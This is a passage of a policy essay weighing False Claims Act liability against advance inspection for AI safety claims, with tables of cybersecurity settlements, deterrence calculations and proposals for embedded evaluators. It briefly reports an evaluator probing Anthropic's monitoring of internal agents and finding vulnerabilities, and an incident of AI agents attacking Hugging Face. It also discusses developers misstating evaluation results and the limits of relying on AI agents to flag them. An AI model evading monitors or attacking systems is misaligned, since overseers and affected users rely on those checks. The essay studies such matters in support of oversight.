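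Rewarding tipsters from the money the attorney general recovers in successful cases would avoid most of these problems. The office could decline to pursue disputes over wording and keep dangerous details out of private hands, though it could also ignore a good tip. If the legislature also wanted to allow private suits, it could start with cases where published evaluation results contradict the developer's own records. An employee with those records could prove such a case without asking a judge to interpret a safety framework.

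## Whether liability after the fact can replace checking beforehand

Since announcing the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021, the Justice Department has settled at least 20 cybersecurity cases for about $102 million. In nearly every one, a company or university had agreed to security requirements and then allegedly took federal money without meeting them. No court ruled on liability in any of the cases. They differ mostly in how the government learned of the alleged failures and whether anyone's information leaked.

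Several cases involved health or insurance data rather than weapons or engines. Comprehensive Health Services, which provided medical care at government sites in Iraq and Afghanistan, allegedly billed the State Department for a secure records system while staff left scanned records on a shared drive. Jelly Bean, a small web-design company, allegedly left the software behind a Florida children's insurance site unpatched for years, until hackers got into more than 500,000 applications. Insight Global supplied contact tracers to Pennsylvania during the pandemic and allegedly let them keep health information in files without passwords. ASRC Federal Data Solutions worked on Medicare, and a hacker broke into a subcontractor's server that held unencrypted screenshots of patients' data.

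Health Net ran health benefits for military families. The government alleged that the company skipped required vulnerability scans, ignored warnings from auditors and its own staff, and falsely certified its compliance, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026).

The case against the consulting firm Guidehouse most resembles a dispute over testing an AI model. New York hired the firm to run a website for pandemic rent relief, under a contract that required security tests before launch. Guidehouse and its subcontractor, Nan McKay, admitted they had not completed the tests. The site opened on June 1, 2021, and closed about twelve hours later because applicants' personal details had appeared online. Both companies acknowledged that the tests might have caught the problem. They paid $11.3 million three years later, which was too late to protect the applicants.

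In the table below, "No" in the last column means the public account of the case mentions no leak. The delay is the year of the settlement minus the year the alleged conduct began.

| Defendant | Settled | Paid ($ million) | Alleged conduct | Delay (years) | Who or what exposed it | Breach or leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Health Services | Mar 2022 | 0.93 | 2012–2019 | 10 | Whistleblowers | No |
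| Aerojet Rocketdyne | Jul 2022 | 9.00 | 2014–2015 | 8 | Whistleblower | Earlier thefts at Rocketdyne |
| Jelly Bean | Mar 2023 | 0.29 | 2014–2020 | 9 | The hack | Yes |
| Verizon | Sep 2023 | 4.09 | 2017–2021 | 6 | The company | No |
| Insight Global | May 2024 | 2.70 | 2020–2021 | 4 | Whistleblower | Data left open online |
| Guidehouse and Nan McKay | Jun 2024 | 11.30 | 2021 | 3 | Whistleblower | Yes |
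| ASRC Federal Data Solutions | Oct 2024 | 0.31 | 2021–2022 | 3 | The hack | Yes |
| Penn State | Oct 2024 | 1.25 | 2018–2023 | 6 | Whistleblower | No |
| Health Net | Feb 2025 | 11.25 | 2015–2018 | 10 | The government | No |
| MORSE | Mar 2025 | 4.60 | 2018–2023 | 7 | Whistleblower | No |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | 8.40 | 2015–2021 | 10 | Whistleblower | No |
| Hill ASC | Jul 2025 | 14.75 | 2018–2023 | 7 | Not disclosed | No |
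| Illumina | Jul 2025 | 9.80 | 2016–2023 | 9 | Whistleblower | No |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant | Jul 2025 | 1.75 | 2018–2020 | 7 | The company | Files sent to Egypt |
| Georgia Tech | Sep 2025 | 0.88 | 2019–2024 | 6 | Whistleblowers | No |
| Swiss Automation | Dec 2025 | 0.42 | Not announced | Unknown | Whistleblower | No |
| LOGZONE | Jun 2026 | 0.51 | 2021–2025 | 5 | The government | No |
| Honeywell Aerospace | Sep 2026 | 2.04 | 2020–2023 | 6 | Whistleblower | No |
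| ILC | Nov 2026 | 13.00 | 2018–2024 | 8 | Whistleblower | No |
| Johnson Controls | Nov 2026 | 5.00 | 2018–2025 | 8 | Whistleblowers | No |

The median delay was seven years. The three shortest delays were all in cases where personal data ended up online or with a hacker. Jelly Bean's alleged neglect began in 2014, but the company settled little more than two years after the hack. A leak is hard to hide and helps investigators know where to look, whereas a missing security plan can go unnoticed until an employee complains.

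Whistleblowers started 13 of the 20 cases, and those 13 produced about two-thirds of the money recovered. That share is smaller than in FCA cases overall. According to the law firm Steptoe, whistleblowers' suits accounted for $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered under the FCA in fiscal 2025, or about 78%.

### Yearly totals and the number of contractors

| Fiscal year | Settlements | Total ($ million) |
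|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 2023 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 2 | 14.0 |
| 2025 | 9 | 53.0 |
| 2026 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2027, to November | 2 | 18.0 |

The Justice Department reported nine cybersecurity settlements totaling $52 million for fiscal 2025. Those figures match the table only if Hill ASC's $14.75 million settlement is included, so the department evidently counted it as a cybersecurity settlement. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the total at triple the previous year's.

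The rise did not last. The three known settlements from fiscal 2026 totaled about 94 percent less than the previous year's nine, though there may be others that drew less notice. ILC and Johnson Controls have since together paid six times as much as those three settlements combined. With so few cases, one or two large defendants determine whether the annual total rises or falls sharply.

Cybersecurity is also a small part of FCA enforcement, under one percent of the $6.8 billion total for fiscal 2025. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that this total includes judgments the government has not collected, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen. Without that verdict, the cybersecurity share is about one percent. According to Covington, the department reported 566 FCA settlements and judgments of all kinds in fiscal 2023, two of which appear in the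 table above.

Eleven of the 20 settlements involved the security of information that defence contractors held. The Pentagon thought more than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment, so in five years about one company in 9,000 settled. That rate understates the chance of catching a liar if most of those companies were honest or merely mistaken. If, for example, 1 percent of them, or 1,000 companies, knowingly overstated their security, 11 settlements would mean that about 1 percent of the liars had paid so far. Cases still under seal will raise that figure, but even ten times as many settlements would bring it only to 11 percent.

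### When lying costs more than it saves

A company that cares only about money will be honest if

p × F > g

where p is the chance that the government catches it and makes it pay, F is the payment, and g is what it gains by lying. The gain is usually the cost of the controls it skipped. If those controls cost more than the contract was worth, an honest company would have turned the contract down, and the gain is only the profit on the contract.

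If a company gains as much from a false attestation as the government loses, and settles for double that loss, the chance of being caught has to exceed one-half for liability to deter it. Triple damages would lower that threshold to one-third. The threshold varies widely across real cases because settlements aren't proportional to what companies saved.

Markus alleged that Aerojet promised him at least $10 million for security and gave him $3.8 million. If Aerojet gained the $6.2 million difference, a $9 million settlement deters only if the chance of paying it is above 69 percent. Aerojet also paid about eight years after its alleged misstatements. At 7 percent interest, $9 million due in eight years costs about $5.2 million today, so on these figures Aerojet would have saved money even if it had been certain to pay.

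Swiss Automation is the closest real case to the hypothetical machine shop. It made metal parts for larger defence contractors and allegedly failed to protect the drawings, although it knew the security rules applied to suppliers too. It paid $421,234, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. The Small Business Administration estimated that compliance with self-assessment costs a small firm about $388,600. If Swiss Automation saved that much, its chance of being caught would have had to exceed 92 percent for the expected payment to outweigh the savings.

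The deterrent was stronger for LOGZONE, which received only $682,193 under its two Navy contracts and paid back $507,144. If 20 percent of that revenue was profit, a 27 percent chance of being caught would have been enough to make the lie unprofitable on average. That threshold is still far above the 1 percent in the estimate above.

These calculations leave out lawyers' fees and lost contracts, which may cost a company more than the settlement. If they came to ten times the settlement, Swiss Automation's threshold would fall from 92 percent to about 8 percent. Many executives also tell the truth without weighing the penalties. But a company that does weigh them has little reason to fear liability unless it expects an employee to sue.

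The person who decides to lie may have left the company by the time it has to pay. A manager who wins a contract with a false score can collect a bonus that year and retire before the subpoena arrives.

### Evidence from Medicare

The best-known estimate of how well FCA suits deter fraud comes from health care. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis compared Medicare spending on services disputed in several large whistleblower suits with spending on similar services, before and after each suit. He estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements deterred about $18.9 billion in spending, or roughly ten dollars for every dollar recovered.

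There are good reasons to doubt that the same ratio holds in cybersecurity, where it would mean that $102 million in settlements prevented about a billion dollars in fraud. A hospital that reads about a suit over a particular procedure can stop billing for it the next day and lose only the income from it, but a contractor that reads about MORSE has to buy equipment and hire people before it can honestly raise its score. Hospitals also have more reason to expect a suit, since health care produced over $5.7 billion of the fiscal 2025 recoveries, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

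Researchers could measure the Medicare effect because every bill enters a database they can study. Only the Pentagon could make a similar measurement with assessment scores, by checking whether contractors lowered them in the months after the MORSE settlement. A sudden increase in corrections would be evidence of deterrence, and would also show how many earlier scores had been wrong. AI evaluation results don't yet have a comparable set of records, and there has been no settlement whose effects anyone could study.

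### Shavell's four considerations

Economists have mostly discussed the choice between liability and prior regulation in terms of accidents. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things on which it depends:

- who knows more about the risk, the authority or the private party
- whether the private party could pay for the full harm
- whether it would face a suit at all
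- what each system costs to run

Liability has an advantage over checking beforehand when a company understands its own risks better than an official could, as AI developers and contractors with unusual networks usually do. Liability is also cheaper to run, because the government investigates a few suspects instead of inspecting everyone. The Pentagon estimates assessors' fees at $31,000 for a small company. At that rate, checking 100,000 contractors would cost $3.1 billion every three years, and large companies would cost more. By contrast, the Justice Department collected its $102 million from only 20 cases.

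Defendants' limited ability to pay and the low chance of a suit both favour regulation over liability. Hill's settlement depended partly on what the company could afford. A large AI developer could easily pay a typical FCA settlement, but perhaps not for the damage if its model helped someone cause an epidemic. The deterrence calculations suggest that the low chance of a suit is the weakest part of cybersecurity enforcement.

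Shavell concluded that activities posing significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he argued that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't know enough about each company's risks and the threat of liability is weaker when companies may escape a suit or be unable to pay.

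Shavell's theory needs some adjustment for the FCA because it assumes an injurer who pays for the harm it causes. Under the FCA, a defendant pays for a false statement, in proportion to what the government lost on the purchase. The Act can therefore punish a lie before anyone is hurt, which ordinary accident law seldom does, but it does nothing about a danger the company honestly describes.

### Why a low minimum standard can help

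In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) found another reason to combine liability with regulation beforehand, which is that companies don't know in advance how much care a court will demand. This reason holds even if every victim sues and every defendant can pay. The American Economic Review published the final version (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990).

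In their model, a company chooses a level of care x. The care costs C(x), and the expected harm from accidents, A(x), falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises C(x) + A(x). But under a negligence rule, the company pays for an accident only if a court later decides that it took too little care. If R(x) is the chance of that, the company minimises C(x) + R(x)A(x).

Uncertainty about the court's standard affects how much care a company takes in two ways. Because the company might escape liability, it counts only part of the harm and takes less care. But a little more care also improves its chance of satisfying the court, which gives it a reason to take more. This second effect is stronger when the standard is fairly predictable, and companies may then even overspend on safety. When the standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes the chance of liability,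 so companies do too little.

Suppose an AI developer must decide how much to spend on testing a model, and thinks a court is equally likely to accept no testing or to demand $8 million worth. The last column adds a legal minimum of $2 million, which rules out the possibility that a court would accept no testing.

| Spending on tests | Expected harm | Cost to society | Developer's expected cost, liability only | Developer's expected cost, with the minimum |
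|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12 million | $12 million | $6 million | Not allowed |
| $2 million | $6 million | $8 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| $4 million | $3 million | $7 million | $5.5 million | $7 million |
| $8 million | $2 million | $10 million | $8 million | $8 million |

Society does best if the developer spends $4 million on testing. Under liability alone, the developer spends $2 million, because it has an even chance of paying nothing for the harm. If the government also requires it to spend at least $2 million, the developer expects to face the stricter court and chooses to spend the full $4 million.

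Kolstad and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Where regulation and liability work best together, regulators should normally set the minimum below the ideal level of care and let the threat of liability motivate the rest. If they set it at the ideal, companies that also fear a suit will overspend on care. The argument needed one more mild assumption, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) supplied in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*.

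The result also depends on the government enforcing its minimum with certainty and on the minimum changing what companies expect from courts. If a suit has no chance of succeeding, liability adds nothing, and the minimum has to be as high as the ideal. Kolstad and colleagues suggested that suits might have no chance when a harm is so new that its consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic.

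California's SB 53 fits this model better than the FCA does, because its good-faith exception covers only reasonable statements. No court has yet decided how much testing makes a statement about catastrophic risk reasonable, so developers face the kind of uncertainty that can lead them to test too little. A modest testing requirement could help, but the one in SB 53 leaves each developer to write its own framework.

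### How AI evaluations differ from network security

Dozens of people may notice that a contractor's network has no antivirus software, but far fewer may know that a developer ran a dangerous-capability test five times and published the best result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers are increasingly using their own models for safety-critical work. This could further reduce the number of potential whistleblowers, because an AI agent that runs a test and summarises the log won't sue if the published number is wrong.

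Honest errors are probably also more common in AI evaluations than in cybersecurity attestations. A contractor can usually check whether its laptops are encrypted by looking at them. But suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a bank's network and gives it clumsy software tools. The model fails, and the developer reports in good faith that the model lacks the ability. A month later, a hacker gives the same model better tools and gets in. The report missed a dangerous ability, but there is no fraud to punish. An outside tester who tried different tools might have caught the mistake.

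The seven-year delay is also a bigger problem for AI. A machine shop may use much the same network for a decade, so a late settlement can still get it fixed. A developer that replaces its model every six months will have released 14 newer ones by the time a typical case settles. The settlement could make the developer more honest about later models, but it would come too late to help anyone who relied on the original one.

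Some of the possible harms also can't be fully compensated. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines such harms, including death and serious injury. Negligence liability alone is inefficient in these cases, and the best policy may combine it with safety rules. The FCA falls further short because its damages are based only on the government's own losses.

Some of these differences make AI developers more likely than contractors to report honestly. There are only a few frontier developers, and journalists and competitors watch them closely. A public accusation of faking a safety test could hurt one of them far more than a settlement would hurt LOGZONE. A developer that wants to be trusted with dangerous systems has reasons to be honest even without the FCA.

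### What liability does well

Liability can bring out information that a developer would never show an inspector, because employees can report it. Auditors work from the records, machines and staff they know about, so they can miss a test that was left out of the records or a manager's request for a better result. Craig and Koza knew why Georgia Tech's own assessors had approved weak controls, which an outside assessor reading the same security plan might not have learned.

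Liability also covers conduct from before anyone thought to inspect. In 2025, for example, the government settled with Health Net over events in 2015. An inspector who visits in June can learn little about a result the developer published in January unless the logs survive, but a whistleblower may have kept a copy of them.

The threat of a suit can make people check before they sign. When a Georgia Tech manager stopped a lab's invoices because of this threat, the lab quickly installed the missing antivirus software, which probably improved its security more than the $875,000 settlement did. Nobody can count how often this happens, because lists of settlements omit companies that correct their statements in time. The calculations above may therefore underestimate deterrence.

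The same fear can lead a developer to remove the figures from its model card. A law can prevent this by specifying what a developer must report, but officials then have to decide which tests matter, and that is much of the work liability was supposed to save them.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models remotely, shortly before release. They could query the model but couldn't see how the developer used it internally. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get the kind of access an employee has to the company's systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. Regulators already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

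Charnock and colleagues describe two early attempts. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

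Both assessments were small, but they took weeks, whereas a typical FCA case takes years. Anthropic also learned about its vulnerabilities without anyone having to prove it had lied. Finding and fixing honest mistakes is the main thing an assessor can do that a fraud suit can't.

An assessor takes up a developer's time and exposes trade secrets. A developer that had published a false result might also worry that the assessor would produce evidence against it, as MORSE's consultant did. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to publish findings, redact secrets and respond to legal demands for information. They want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Developers could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing ones.

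The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment, and may be most tempted to when it has something to hide. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.

The shortage of assessors that held back CMMC would be a much smaller problem for frontier AI. Ten full-time evaluators at each of five developers, at $500,000 per evaluator, would cost $25 million a year. Qualified evaluators may be hard to find because the developers want to hire them too, but the cost would be tiny compared with what those companies spend on their models.

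### Combining signatures, spot checks and rewards

Spot checks can achieve much of what full inspection would if a false statement carries a penalty. Suppose whistleblowers would expose 5 percent of lies, and an inspector also has a 20 percent chance of checking each company every year. Over three years, a lie would go undetected with probability 0.95 × 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The remaining 51 percent chance of being caught is just enough to deter a company that would have to pay double its gain. This assumes that every check of a lying company finds the lie. If inspectors missed half the lies they checked for, the chance of being caught would fall to about 31 percent, and even triple damages would not quite be enough to deter the company.

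Checking 20 percent of 100,000 contractors each year would take 20,000 checks, more than the Pentagon could have staffed. If frontier developers released 40 models a year, the same rate would require only eight checks. The government could check every important release, or repeat a few tests on each one, choosing the tests only after the developer has published its results.

The developer should sign its attestation before it knows which tests the evaluator will repeat. A named executive could state which version the developer tested and under what settings, and affirm that it has reported every run. The developer would also have to keep the logs and a copy of the model so that the evaluator could repeat the tests.

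Repeated tests will sometimes give different results for innocent reasons. A rule that treats every difference as fraud would encourage developers to test less and report their results vaguely. Developers should be able to correct an honest mistake without penalty if they do so soon after discovering it. A 30-day deadline would protect a developer whose testing script had miscounted refusals, but it would not have excused MORSE, which kept its old score for eleven months.

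Rewards for whistleblowers are still useful when an inspector is on site. A team determined to mislead an evaluator can prepare a special version of the model or hide a log, and the former Accenture manager is accused of something similar. Colleagues who know about the deception can report it. The reward should depend on how serious the lie is, not on the contract price.

The law should also allow an embedded evaluator to report a false statement to a government body, despite any confidentiality agreement with the developer. Paying evaluators a bounty for such reports would be riskier. A developer would be reluctant to give full access to someone who could earn a large sum by suing it, and an evaluator who expected a share of the penalty might delay reporting a false statement until the penalty was larger. A body the developer doesn't control could avoid both problems by paying evaluators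 a salary that doesn't depend on their findings.

How much checking the government needs beforehand depends on how well liability works in each setting. When an agency pays $3 million for a chatbot and specifies the tests in the contract, a few repeated tests and the threat of an FCA suit may be enough. When a developer uses a dangerous model only internally and sells nothing to the government, the FCA offers no protection. By the reasoning of Kolstad and colleagues, prior checks must then provide the full level of safety unless other laws fill the gap.
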